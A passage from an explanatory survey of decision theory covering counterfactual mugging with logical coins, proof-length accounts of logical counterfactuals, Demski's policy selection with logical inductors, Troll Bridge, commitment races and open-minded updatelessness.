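In every case, an agent who always pays actually receives $9,900, and an agent who always refuses receives nothing. Some proponents conclude that considering only the outcome that has occurred is a mistake, and that this supports paying in counterfactual mugging too.

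The first conclusion is sound if it means that the agent should consider what she would have done had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the coin lands heads and she treats her response to tails as fixed. Refusing then leaves her $100 better off, whatever that response is. She reasons the same way about tails, so she refuses on both and gets nothing. An agent who ranks all four policies before the toss would pay on both, because that is worth $9,900, while paying on only one side averages $4,950.

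The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the payer in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma gets her reward in the actual world. If the same procedure produces her responses to heads and to tails, and nothing about the two sides gives it a reason to respond differently, then supposing that she pays on heads means supposing that she would also pay on tails. Omega predicts this and gives her $10,000. The same reasoning leads her to take one box in Newcomb's problem. She can accept it without caring at all about the version of herself who saw tails, who is the only one to benefit from her paying in counterfactual mugging.

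A proponent could make the two sides less alike, for instance by having Omega ask for $200 on tails. The agent can no longer assume that she will respond to both requests the same way, so she has a stronger reason to compare whole policies. Paying on both sides is still best on average, earning $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. But every dollar still goes to an agent who exists. The variant supports choosing policies that take other people's forecasts into account, and someone convinced by it can still refuse Nesov's Omega once the coin has landed tails.

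It is more useful to someone who rejects the successor argument because it involves impossible worlds. If Omega uses the parity of a digit of pi instead of a coin, a consistent payer again receives $9,900 in the only world there is, whatever the digit is. She can pay for that reason without giving any weight to worlds where pi is different. She does have to assume that Omega can predict how she would have responded if the calculation had come out the other way.

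## Whether the logical coin problem is well defined

In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the arguments for and against paying all assume that there is a fact about what the agent would have done if the digit had been different, and that Omega can predict it. If there is no such fact, Omega has no rule for awarding the prize, and the agent has no definite bet to accept or decline.

### Verifying something false

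jacobt raised this objection in a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. In his version, Omega works out whether the millionth digit of pi is even. If it is, the agent checks this for herself, and Omega then asks her for $1,000. If the digit is odd, Omega gives her $1,000,000 if and only if she would have paid if it had been even.

If the digit is odd, Omega has to determine what the agent would do after verifying that it is even. But an agent who calculates correctly finds that the digit is odd, so she never reaches that decision. An ordinary coin doesn't raise this problem, because nothing about the agent prevents her from seeing tails. jacobt concluded that the question of what she would do after verifying that the digit is even has no answer.

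The objection applies only if the agent checks the digit herself. If she believes what Omega tells her about it, Omega can simulate her and lie to the simulation. Omega could also ask what she would do if her calculation malfunctioned and returned "even", but jacobt thought this changes the subject to whether she should doubt her own faculties. Omega would also have to choose which malfunction to imagine, and the choice can change its prediction. For example, an agent who calculates the digit by two methods and pays only if both return "even" would pay if both malfunctioned but refuse if only one did.

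jacobt objects that Omega, like the agent, has to reason about an impossible world. A participant in the discussion agreed that the even world looks just as impossible from the odd world as the odd world does from the even one. Stating the problem and solving it therefore looked like similar tasks, since both require an account of logical counterfactuals.

Dai had noticed the same difficulty but didn't think it affected his case of the paperclip and staples maximisers. In that case, the agent in control decides whether to hand over control, and no predictor pays out according to a counterfactual. The paperclip maximiser has to work out what the staples maximiser would have done in the impossible world, but Dai doesn't have to settle this to state the rules. The other participant still found the two cases very similar, because judging whether the exchange is fair requires considering how the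 staples maximiser would have assessed its partner in that world. Dai's distinction shows that he can state his problem, but doesn't make it easier to solve.

### Going by the shorter proof

One commenter answered jacobt by sketching a program in which a function calculates the parity of the digit and a separate line determines from the result whether to pay. Omega can examine that line and see what the program would do with each result, even though the function will only ever return one of them.

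Another participant turned this into a general rule. If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", because anything follows from a false supposition. Under the rule, Omega should treat the statement with the shorter proof as true.

Suppose the agent's code makes her pay whenever her calculation returns "even". Proving this from the code might take 200 lines, and proving that the digit is odd might take a million.

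- To prove that she pays if the digit is even, Omega assumes the result "even" and follows her code for 200 lines.
- To prove that she refuses if the digit is even, Omega has to show that the digit is odd and then use the false supposition, which takes about a million lines.

If she would both pay and refuse on an even digit, the digit can't be even, so combining the proofs of the two statements gives a proof that it is odd. The proof of the second statement must therefore have nearly a million lines itself. Omega predicts that she would pay.

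A commenter objected that for an agent like this, the rule only compares the proof that she pays with the proof that the digit is odd, and the proof about the digit need not be longer. If somebody found a 50-line proof that the digit is odd, both statements about the agent would have proofs of about 50 lines, and which was shorter would depend on details of notation. The agent might then lose the prize because the digit was easy to prove odd, and the commenter asked why she should be penalised for that.

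The reply was that a logical coin may need to be harder to prove than simple statements about the agent, so a statement as simple as 1 = 1 doesn't count. This saves the rule by restricting the problem, but how hard a fact is to prove depends on what one already knows. Another commenter suggested studying how proof lengths change when one adds theorems as axioms, so that using them adds nothing to a proof's length, and expected different agents to find different dependencies natural. Omega has calculated the digit before it makes its prediction. If it adds the result to its axioms, the proof that the digit is odd has one line, and the rule no longer gives a useful answer. Omega therefore has to measure the proofs as if it didn't know the digit.

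A short proof can also give the wrong counterfactual when no easy fact interferes. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a proof that starts by assuming an agent acts in a certain way. It follows that the agent's search for a proof succeeded, and therefore that the statement it was trying to prove is true. Every step is valid, but the reasoning runs from effect to cause, like arguing that if a woman had carried an umbrella today, it would have been raining. In a causal graph, Pearl's operation blocks such inferences by cutting the arrows into the variable being set. The post finds no good equivalent for proofs.

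*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* records an attempt to define counterfactual implication without using proof length. It gives every theory a quality, which is 1 if the theory is consistent, and gives each statement the quality of the best theory that contains it. A "counterfactually implies" B if "A and B" has the same quality as A. Under this definition, Omega would ask whether the best theory in which the digit is even is also one in which the agent pays.

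This definition fails for Peano arithmetic (PA). If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding either the claim that PA is consistent or its denial creates no contradiction. Both combinations have quality 1, the same as PA. By the definition, PA therefore counterfactually implies both that it is consistent and that it isn't. Omega would have the same problem with any agent whose payment and refusal fit an even digit equally well.

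### Short, medium and long proofs

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* proposed a more exact model of the suggestion that a coin must be hard, using proofs of three lengths. The post distinguishes cases such as "agent simulates predictor", where an agent gains for herself by ignoring what she has calculated, from counterfactual mugging, where the gains go to versions of her that she no longer believes in.

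- The agent considers only short proofs.
- The predictor considers medium proofs, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. A short proof shows that they are long enough.
- Only a long proof determines how the coin fell.

The coin is a mathematical statement. If it is true and the agent pays, the agent loses $100. If it is false and there is a medium proof of "if the coin is true, the agent pays", the agent gets $10,000. In every other case the agent gets nothing.

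These rules avoid jacobt's objection because the predictor only has to search for a proof, not imagine the agent verifying something false. Whether a medium proof exists is a definite fact.

For each action, the agent looks for short proofs of what it would receive if the coin is true and what it would receive if the coin is false. It adds the two amounts and takes the action with the highest total. Adding them weights both cases equally, as an updateless agent would if it thought them equally likely. The argument that the proof-searching agent pays has three steps.

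1. If the agent pays, a medium proof can follow its program and show that it pays. The agent then also pays if the coin is true, so the predictor has the proof it needs. A short proof can establish all this, and it gives paying a total of −$100 + $10,000 = $9,900.
2. Refusing could beat this total only if an agent that refuses would still get the $10,000 when the coin is false. For that, there would have to be a medium proof of "if the coin is true, the agent pays".
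3. If the agent refuses, there is also a medium proof that it refuses. Together, the two proofs would make a medium proof that the coin is false. But only a long proof can determine how the coin fell, so this is impossible.

The agent therefore pays. The commenter first presented this as a victory for updateless reasoning, then called the model defective. The third step relies on the coin being hard, which the person who set the problem knows but the agent doesn't.

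### An agent that cannot tell how hard the coin is

The agent cannot prove that there is no medium proof that the coin is false. If there is one, anything follows from supposing that the coin is true, including that the agent pays. The predictor would then find the proof it looks for whether or not the agent pays, so it would also reward agents that refuse.

| Action | If the coin is true | If the coin is false | Total |
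|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| Refuse, when the coin is hard | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse, when a medium proof shows that the coin is false | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The agent can prove the total in the first row, but it can't tell which of the other two rows is correct. In the last row, refusing is $100 better than paying.

To rule out the last row, the agent would have to prove that a certain statement has no medium proof. This is at least as hard as proving that medium proofs never lead to a contradiction, because if they did, every statement would have a medium proof. Short proofs can't show that medium proofs are consistent, for much the same reason that PA can't prove its own consistency.

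So the agent pays because paying is the only action it can evaluate, not because it has compared $9,900 for paying with $0 for refusing. If Omega asked for $20,000 and offered the same $10,000 prize, the total for paying would be −$10,000. This defect would still make the agent pay, because it could prove no other total, even though it can never lose money by refusing.

The commenter considered this the main problem with logical coins in general. An agent too weak to prove how the coin fell is also too weak to prove that the result is hard to determine. A proof of the result might be only slightly harder to find than the proofs the agent has already checked, so the agent has no grounds for keeping the coin separate from its reasoning about itself. The commenter expected the same problem if the agent used a logical inductor instead of proofs, because no amount of easy reasoning could rule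 out an easy way to determine the result.

#### Guessing instead of proving

Another commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent who assigns probabilities could guess that a coin is hard from experience with similar facts, or from cryptographers' assumptions about which calculations are infeasible. On this view, if she has no basis for such a guess, she is right to allow for the chance that the coin is easy and the predictor works it out.

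This reply makes it possible to compare paying with refusing. Let *h* be the probability that the predictor can't prove the coin false when it is false. When the coin is false, an agent whose policy is to pay gets $10,000, and one whose policy is to refuse expects $10,000 × (1 − *h*). If the coin is equally likely to be true or false, paying is better by 0.5 × ($10,000*h* − $100) on average. This is positive when *h* is above 1%, so the agent needs only slight confidence that the coin is hard to disprove. If Omega asks for $20,000 instead of $100, paying is worse for every value of *h*, so she refuses.

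The proposer of the model conceded that a logical inductor might quickly become confident that the coin is hard. In that case, the agent could spend a small fixed time choosing the program that looks best and then run it. She would choose a program that pays Omega. If she faced a simple bet on the digit instead, she would choose a program that calculates the digit before betting.

The remaining question is how long the fixed time should be. If the agent stops too early, her beliefs may be so poor that she doesn't understand the problem and acts randomly. If she continues too long, she learns that the coin fell against her and refuses. The commenter who had defended guessing saw no clear line between the two, and gave the example of a coin that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Many quick checks give evidence about whether a number is prime, and the commenter asked how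 many the agent should use.

The number of checks can change whether a policy of paying is worthwhile. Suppose Omega uses a 100-digit number, and pays $10,000 if it is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. The policy is worthwhile if the chance that the 100-digit number is prime exceeds one in 101.

| What the agent has established | Chance that the number is prime | Expected value of paying |
|---|---|---|
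| It has 100 digits | 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| It is also odd | 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| It is also not a multiple of 5 | 1 in 92 | $10 |
| It is also not a multiple of 3 | 1 in 61 | $65 |
| It has a factor | 0 | −$100 |

An agent who only counts the digits refuses to pay. One who also looks at the last digit pays, and one who finishes the calculation and finds a factor refuses. All three use the same payoffs and decision rule, and differ only in when they stopped calculating.

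A participant in the same discussion thought there was no alternative to full updatelessness, because an AI system would not remain reflectively inconsistent for long. The reply was that reflective consistency may be incompatible with logical uncertainty, in which case researchers might have to give it up and find another way to get what they wanted from it. *Doubts about Updatelessness* reports similar misgivings, also prompted by the logical coin, about whether full updatelessness is achievable.

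### How the predictor chose the fact

The agent can't decide whether to bet on a statement from her uncertainty about it alone. She also needs to consider why Omega is asking about that statement. This was the concern of the critic in the previous section, who would pay if Omega tossed a coin to choose between odd and even. A physical coin toss prevents Omega from influencing which side wins, but nothing comparable limits Omega's choice of a mathematical fact.

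The other side tested the critic's position with a selection that involves no coin. Omega checks whether the 10<sup>10</sup>th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5, and rewards the agent if it is. Omega chose these numbers because people have ten fingers, and chose a reward over a punishment by an equally irrelevant rule about the letters in the two words. The critic answered that if he could verify that there was no other reason for these choices, he would act as if he had a 30% chance of winning. He would do so even if Omega had used the 10th decimal digit, which he could easily find out is 5. He reasoned that nobody could use an honest attempt at randomness to drain him of money.

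A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* began from a similar view. Omega says that it would have given the agent $100 if the second prime number were 4, provided that she would otherwise have given it $1. The second prime is 3. The commenter thought that the agent should use her real uncertainty about how Omega came to pick this fact, rather than pretend to be ignorant about primes. But she already knows which fact Omega picked, so she would have to set that knowledge aside. The commenter didn't know how to do this or how far back to go, possibly to the initial conditions of the universe.

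The reply was that the agent should choose her policy by her own prior beliefs, since this is what makes UDT reflectively consistent. If she always thought the world where she gets $1,000,000 was incredibly unlikely, she shouldn't give up $10 for its sake merely because Omega thought it likely. At those stakes, she should refuse if her prior probability for that world is below about one in 100,000.

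The replier then noticed an exception. Omega might simulate the agent with altered beliefs, so that her simulated self considers the other world likely. She would want that version of herself to pay. The replier first called this unfair, because no agent can do well if Omega may edit its mind. But the agent and her edited copy each control what the other receives, so they might cooperate as in a prisoner's dilemma. Even then, she shouldn't deal with an Omega that she expects will nearly always ask for money and almost never give it.

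The first commenter withdrew the claim about the second prime but gave a better example of why selection matters. Suppose Omega searches for complicated false statements and asks for $100 each time it finds one. The agent can't tell whether such a statement is true, so she may give it a probability of one half and expect $4,950 from a policy of paying, but she loses $100 every time. She was right to be unsure of the statement when she considered it on its own, but Omega's choice of it is decisive evidence that it is false. If she knows how the search works, she can be certain the statement is false without proving anything about it, and she should refuse to pay.

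Now suppose Omega selects true and false statements equally often. It asks the agent for $100 after a false statement, and gives her $10,000 after a true one if she would have paid after a false one. This time it selects "P and not P" and asks her for $100. The replier thought the right response depends on how we define the decision problem. If the agent is choosing a policy for this statement alone, she had no chance of receiving the $10,000, since a contradiction can't be true. If she is choosing a policy for every statement Omega might have selected, paying is worth $4,950 a game on average, so it may be right to pay here too.

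She should pay even when the statement is obviously false. Suppose that a tenth of the false statements are obviously false, and that after selecting a true statement Omega predicts her response to a false one drawn at random. Refusing to pay on the obvious ones would save her $100 in one game out of 20, or $5 a game on average. But it would also lose her the $10,000 prize in one game out of 20, or $500 a game.

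jacobt's objection doesn't apply to this game. After selecting a true statement, Omega has to predict how the agent would respond if it had selected a different, false one, and she could really have faced that request. The objection returns if the prize depends on what she would have done had the same statement been false. A fair method of selection therefore makes the problem well defined, but only because Omega's choice of statement now does the work of an ordinary coin.

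## Choosing a policy before finishing the calculation

An agent that bets on a logical coin has to calculate for long enough to understand the bet, but not so long that it learns the result. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) suggested that the agent can choose a policy using the beliefs it has after a little calculation, and then keep calculating. The policy determines how it uses the later results. Such an agent wins "agent simulates predictor" (ASP) and also pays Omega when a logical coin falls against it, as long as it chooses the policy at a suitable time.

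### Logical inductors

Demski's agent takes its beliefs from a logical inductor, which works like a market in mathematical statements. Simple programs trade shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, and the price of a share is the inductor's probability for that statement. The inductor sets prices so that no trader with limited computing time can keep making money at little risk. For example, if statements of some kind keep turning out to be true while their shares cost 50 cents, a trader could profit by buying all those shares, so the inductor has to raise the price.

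Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain how logical induction relaxes a familiar test of rational belief. The test deems a person's probabilities irrational if a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. In mathematics, any bookmaker who has calculated further than she has can do this, which shows only that he knows more. When Scott Garrabrant and colleagues devised logical inductors in 2016, they therefore required only that such bets be hard to find. An inductor's beliefs improve as it runs, but its early beliefs can be almost anything.

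### Fixing the policy at step 20

Demski considers an endless series of decision problems. In problem *n*, the agent has time to run its inductor for *n* steps. It also has a rule, *f*, that gives a much smaller number of steps, such as the logarithm of *n*.

1. The agent runs the inductor for *f*(*n*) steps.
2. Using those early beliefs, it estimates how much each policy on a list would earn, and chooses the best. A policy here is a program that reads the inductor's later beliefs and returns an action.
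3. It runs the inductor for the full *n* steps, gives the resulting beliefs to the policy, and takes the action that the policy returns.

The agent occasionally follows a random policy instead. Without this, an agent offered a choice between $5 and $10 might believe that taking the $10 would harm it, and so never take it or find out that it was wrong.

Suppose *n* is 1,000,000 and *f* is the base-2 logarithm, so *f*(*n*) is about 20. In ASP, the predictor runs an inductor too, but only for 1,000 steps.

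| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 | The agent chooses its policy |
| 1,000 | The predictor makes its forecast and fills box B or leaves it empty |
| 1,000,000 | The agent finishes calculating and its policy returns an action |

At step 20, the agent hasn't calculated the forecast, so it can still expect the forecast to depend on its policy. The predictor has time to repeat those 20 steps and find out which policy the agent chose. The agent might compare three policies:

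- **Take only box B, whatever the later beliefs are.** The predictor foresees this, and the agent gets $1,000,000.
- **Take both boxes, whatever the later beliefs are.** The predictor foresees this too, and the agent gets $1,000.
- **Take whichever action looks better at the end.** By then the agent will have calculated the forecast, so it will take both boxes. The predictor expects this, and the agent gets $1,000.

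The agent chooses the first policy. It later works out that box B is full and still leaves the $1,000, because its policy doesn't use that information. If the predictor stopped at step 5, the agent could calculate the forecast before choosing a policy, and would lose the million as Drescher's agent does. The method therefore works only if the agent chooses its policy well before the predictor stops.

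The best policy also depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. If the predictor fills box B whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box, the agent can take both boxes in just under 5% of games, which adds almost $50 to its average winnings. If the amount in box B is instead proportional to the predictor's confidence, taking both boxes in another 1% of games gains the agent $10 on average but costs it $10,000, so it should always take only box B.

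In counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, the agent's decision depends on how hard the coin is to calculate. With the usual prize of $10,000 and payment of $100, a coin that has fallen against the agent leads to these results:

| Steps needed to calculate the coin | What the agent believes at step 20 | Value of a policy of paying | Response to Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Either result is equally likely | $4,950 | Pays |
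| 10 | The coin has fallen against it | −$100 | Refuses |

The agent that pays has known since step 500 that it lost. It hasn't forgotten the result or doubted it.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like these at the beginning and immediately decide what to do. Demski answered that an inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise such problems. He also didn't think that all information divides into facts to use and facts to ignore. A policy can respond to a fact in more complicated ways, and the agent can choose among those too.

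#### Whether the agent knows that it exists

Demski's flower-planting case shows how much an agent's choice can depend on what it knows when it chooses. Somebody builds an agent to plant flowers, but gives it goals that have nothing to do with flowers. The builder examines the code first, and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. Planting them sets back the agent's goals somewhat, but less than never existing would.

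If the agent chooses its policy before it can tell whether the builder ran it, it will choose to plant flowers. The case then has the same structure as ASP, with the agent's existence in place of the million. But an agent normally has some information about itself from the start, such as its sensor readings. If it can infer from this that it exists, its choice of policy will no longer seem to affect whether the builder ran it, and it has no reason to plant anything. A slower *f* doesn't help, because the agent had this information before it began to calculate.

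### Choosing when to choose

An agent that chose its policy at step 5 would pay for the coin that takes 10 steps to calculate. But its beliefs would be worse in other respects, and it might choose a policy without understanding what Omega was offering. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that pays for easily calculated coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously. His method leaves open which *f* to use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. He calls it a "dirty hack", but one that solves more problems than the others he knew of.

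At step 20, the agent may not have beliefs about its own problem yet. The inductor considers longer sentences as it runs, and a sentence that mentions a very large *n* may be too long at that stage. Demski has the agent evaluate each policy on an unspecified problem for which *f* gives the same number of steps. If *f* rounds the logarithm to the nearest whole number, 20 steps could mean any *n* between about 741,000 and 1,483,000, so the policy has to adapt to the actual value later.

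Comparing many policies introduces another risk, because the one that looks best may be one the agent has overestimated. If this happened regularly, a trader in the inductor's market could profit by betting that the policies with the highest estimates would earn less than expected. Demski therefore lets the list of policies grow slowly enough for traders to find and correct the error. He expects that a suitable growth rate exists, but didn't work out the details.

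Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought the proposal was very close to UDT2, an earlier idea in which the agent decides how long to think before choosing a policy. Demski replied that his version has a precise definition and that *f* controls how updateless the agent is. In his follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he treats the two as more alike, since an agent with a fixed *f* can always choose a policy of thinking for longer before committing. But to make that choice sensibly, the agent needs to know how poor its early beliefs are, and logical inductors offer essentially no guarantee that it will.

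Policy selection also provides a limited substitute for the missing account of logical counterfactuals. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and see what each one gets. An agent inside the problem can't do this, because it is a particular program with a particular output. Demski recovers much of the outside view by going back to a stage when the agent hasn't yet worked out its own output or the forecast. At step 20 the forecast still seems to vary with the policy, and at step 1,000,000 it doesn't. He thinks no stage is uniquely correct, although some have most of the properties people expect of a counterfactual. On this view, two functional decision theorists who disagree about whether to draw an arrow to the weak predictor may be looking at the same problem after different amounts of calculation.

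### Troll Bridge

Some failures don't depend on choosing the right *f*. In Troll Bridge, an agent can stay and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10. If the agent crosses only because it is trying out a random policy, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that crosses because crossing looks best is safe, so it should apparently cross every time.

Demski, who credits the main ideas to the researcher Sam Eisenstat, sketches a proof that the agent eventually refuses to cross. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

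1. Suppose that the agent has proved S by the time it chooses its policy, and that it crosses anyway.
2. It can't be crossing because that looked best, since it has proved that crossing is worth 0 and knows that staying is worth 5.
3. It must therefore be trying out a random policy, so the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0.
4. So if the agent can prove S in time, S is true.
5. The agent can follow this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove S.

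Once the agent finds this proof, it crosses only when it follows a random policy, and the troll destroys the bridge each time. The agent's experience then seems to confirm that the bridge is dangerous. A slower-growing *f* delays this, but any *f* that keeps growing will eventually give the agent enough time to find the proof.

The argument applies only when *n* is large enough for the agent's early beliefs to be consistent with what it has proved. Demski had not checked the sketch in detail, and Christiano didn't believe it. Christiano thought both "large enough" and the use of Löb's theorem needed great care, and suggested considering a trader who starts with 90% of the market's money and wants the agent to cross. Demski answered that this trader would lose everything immediately if the inductor's probability for a statement jumped to 100% as soon as it found a proof. He said the argument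 might fail if the probability only rose quickly, and agreed that somebody should check. Another reason for caution is that an inductor has found only finitely many proofs at any step, while Löb's theorem in its usual form concerns everything a system can ever prove.

The difficulty is clearer for an idealised agent without an inductor. *Troll Bridge*, a later account of Eisenstat's results, includes an agent that knows every logical consequence of its axioms and assigns probabilities to everything else. It follows a version of the diagonal rule, which makes it cross if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Staying is worth 0, crossing safely is worth 10, and crossing when the troll destroys the bridge is worth −10. The rule could make the agent cross only if its logic were inconsistent. An agent that thought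 there was a 1% chance of this would expect 9.8 from crossing. But a similar proof makes the agent certain that crossing is worth −10, so it never weighs the risk. It would still refuse to cross if the destruction of the bridge left it only a millionth of a point worse off than staying.

A reader thought the refusal to cross sounded sane in plain English. The reader reasoned that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge would blow up. The reply compared this to choosing a move in chess. A player who assumes that she would make a certain move only if she had gone mad will expect to play the rest of the game badly, and will reject the move without examining it. She should work out what the move would lead to before deciding whether making it would be mad.

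Troll Bridge is a problem for attempts to repair proof-based agents with the diagonal rule. The rule is meant to stop an agent from rejecting a good action because of a spurious proof, as it may in Newcomb's problem, but an agent with the rule can still reject a good action because it sees no reason it would take that action except the rule itself. Random experiments serve the same purpose as the rule and have the same weakness. An agent that learns only from rewards and doesn't search for proofs might also never learn to cross, but it will keep crossing if it starts out confident enough that the bridge is safe.

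### Knowledge that helps only someone else

An agent that uses policy selection takes one box in ASP and pays Omega in counterfactual mugging for the same reason, but someone might want the first result without the second. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski calls cases like ASP "all-upside", because the agent itself gains, and counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside", because only other possible versions of the agent gain.

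The distinction matters because a theory can handle one kind of case without the other. Asymptotic decision theory was designed to recommend taking one box in ASP, but it gives no reason to pay Omega. Demski suggests combining a method that does perfectly in all-upside cases with one that offers some weaker guarantee in mixed-upside cases.

One commenter objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. In ASP, an agent that has calculated that box B is empty gets nothing by taking only that box, though an agent disposed to take one box would have found it full. The commenter argued that the cases differ in whether the agent can prevent its own situation from arising. An agent that takes only box B in ASP would never have faced an empty box, whereas an agent that pays Omega is still in the same situation, with $100 less.

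Demski agreed, saying that a commitment to take one box replaces a bad outcome with a better one whatever the odds, while a commitment to pay Omega is a gamble that depends on the odds. He considers all-upside decisions much more objective because it is unclear which early probabilities a logically uncertain agent ought to use.

#### Whether consistency requires both

The commenter who saw no alternative to full updatelessness rejected any theory that is updateless only in all-upside cases. This is the successor argument applied to the choice between theories, since a theory that recommends not paying Omega also recommends replacing itself with another theory.

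How much this proves depends on what consistency means. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post by Demski's collaborator Martín Soto, pointed out that philosophers describe a "sophisticated" agent who predicts her later choices and makes only plans she will carry out. She knows she would refuse to pay Omega after losing the toss, so she never plans to pay, and she is consistent in the sense that she never breaks a plan. Wei Dai replied that before the toss she would still change her decision theory if she could. Refusing to pay can therefore be rational if rationality only forbids abandoning one's plans, but not if it also forbids wanting a different decision theory.

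Demski and colleagues prove that updateless agents can meet the stricter standard in a simple setting. They consider an agent that ranks whole policies, including policies of modifying itself, on problems where only its resulting behaviour matters. For any policy that includes a modification, some policy without one leads to the same behaviour and so does just as well. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

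They don't find this result very satisfying. It assumes that the agent chooses its response to everything it might observe in one enormous calculation, so its later self never has to make a decision that its earlier self must trust. A realistic agent has to think again when a new situation arises. They also prove a result for agents that choose one action at a time, but it requires strong assumptions, including that the agent can estimate the value of its later choices as well as if it already knew them. Neither result covers an agent that is still uncertain about mathematics. Policy selection doesn't fill this gap, because the agent that fixes its policy at step 20 can later reconsider it only in ways the policy already allows.

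### Whether a rule could separate useful knowledge from harmful knowledge

Demski asked whether there is a principled way for an agent to wait until its beliefs are sensible without learning the facts it should be updateless about. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested adding a stage. The agent would apply *f* twice to reach a very early set of beliefs, and use those to decide how its somewhat later beliefs should choose a policy. With the numbers above, it would make the first decision at about step 4, choose a policy at step 20, and act at step 1,000,000.

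This could help with the coin that takes 10 steps. At step 4, the agent might decide that at step 20 it should choose as if it didn't know how such coins fell, and it would then pay. But somebody could use a coin that takes only three steps, and beliefs at step 4 are even less reliable than beliefs at step 20. Soto, who had tried similar arrangements with Demski, replied that more stages give an agent more protection from facts it would rather not act on, but also make it follow more of its earliest self's silly decisions.

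Soto thinks no general solution exists. To stop at the right point, an agent would have to know in advance which information it should use. Unless it happens to start with the right beliefs, it can find this out only by thinking, and by then it may already have learned what it should have ignored. Soto agrees that some choices of *f* may work well for the problems agents face, but thinks people will have to discover them by looking at those problems.

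Demski also wants to rely on human judgement about which facts an agent should be updateless about, because an error in either direction could be serious. An AI system that ignores too many facts might give up control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that uses too many might miss chances to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does.

#### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. On his account, an updateless agent can learn anything safely, because it responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. It needs to stay ignorant only if somebody punishes it for knowing something.

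Soto accepted this. He said his argument is about whether an agent's actions should depend on a fact, not whether the agent should learn it. This dependence can help the agent respond well, but it can also give other agents a way to exploit the agent. The agent has to decide between these possibilities using its prior beliefs, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Yudkowsky's account explains how an agent can follow a good early plan while it learns, but it doesn't guarantee that the early plan is good, which is what Soto doubts.

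#### Ignoring observations but not calculations

A commenter on Soto's post proposed that an agent be updateless about what it observes but use everything it calculates. Such an agent would pay Omega when the offer depends on an ordinary coin and refuse when it depends on a digit of pi. The commenter was willing to accept the loss from refusing, partly because logical counterfactual muggings seem rare and partly because the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. An agent that expected many such offers could build another agent to accept them.

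Soto answered that there is no sharp line between learning by calculation and learning by observation, a difficulty Drescher had raised with his theorem-prover example. The commenter saw no problem, because one can define an agent that updates on whatever it computes internally but not on what comes through its sensors. That definition may be clear enough to program, but it doesn't show that the difference matters, which Drescher doubted.

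Soto's stronger reply was that other agents may not follow the rule. If they commit before calculating much, an agent that always responds to what it calculates will have to adapt to them. Building a second agent when the need arises is not enough, because the first agent would have to build it before it had thought enough to know whether doing so was wise.

Diffractor aims to show that good updateless policies needn't be very hard to compute and can do well in the long run, assuming an agent doesn't meet too many facts that it would be better off not using.

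### When two agents both choose early

Two agents that choose their policies early can get into a commitment race, as a blackmailer and his victim can. Suppose two agents play chicken, and one chooses its policy at step 20 of its calculation while the other chooses at step 10. By step 20, the first agent may have calculated that the other will drive straight ahead whatever happens, so the first agent's best policy is to swerve. It would have done better to choose at step 5, but then the other agent would have a reason to choose at step 2.

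Each agent gains by choosing before the other, but the earlier it chooses, the less it understands about the game. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Ranking whole policies worsens the problem because an agent has to choose among more options in less time.

UDT was meant to let an agent cooperate with the other versions of itself that might have existed, which is possible because they share a prior. Two separate agents may have different priors. People who have lived in the same world for a long time have similar beliefs because they have learned similar things, but an updateless agent sets that knowledge aside. Demski concludes that agents probably have to learn how others behave before they can coordinate with them, and wonders whether they could learn which problems call for updateless behaviour,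 instead of starting with a fixed prior and never revising it. He still thinks it wise to be updateless about ordinary observations, but he is uncomfortable treating calculations so differently because he doesn't expect a clean division between the two.

### Revising the prior

An agent may also choose a bad policy because it has overlooked a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that an agent who discovers a new possibility should ask what prior she ought to have had if she had known about it from the start, then follow whichever plan still open to her looks best by that prior. They leave logical uncertainty aside, but the idea applies to any agent that has to choose before it has thought of everything.

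Their example is a game of chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first but foresees how Alice will respond. A normal predictor swerves if it expects her to drive straight regardless of what it does, while a crazy one never swerves.

| Alice's policy if the predictor drives straight | Payoff against a normal predictor | Payoff against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 0 | −10 |
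| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

Alice should swerve if she thinks the predictor has more than a one in ten chance of being crazy. Suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors and has committed to driving straight. She then sees the predictor drive straight, which she had thought impossible, and it occurs to her that it may be crazy. If she decides that she should have given each type a probability of one half, driving straight has an expected value of −5, so she swerves.

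A normal predictor can foresee this open-mindedness and exploit it. It drives straight to make Alice think of crazy predictors, and she gets −1 when a stubborn Alice would have got 0. She could avoid this by refusing to change her plan whenever changing it would let somebody exploit her, but then she would crash into any predictor that really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always avoid exploitation and also be best by the revised prior, and they prefer to accept some exploitation.

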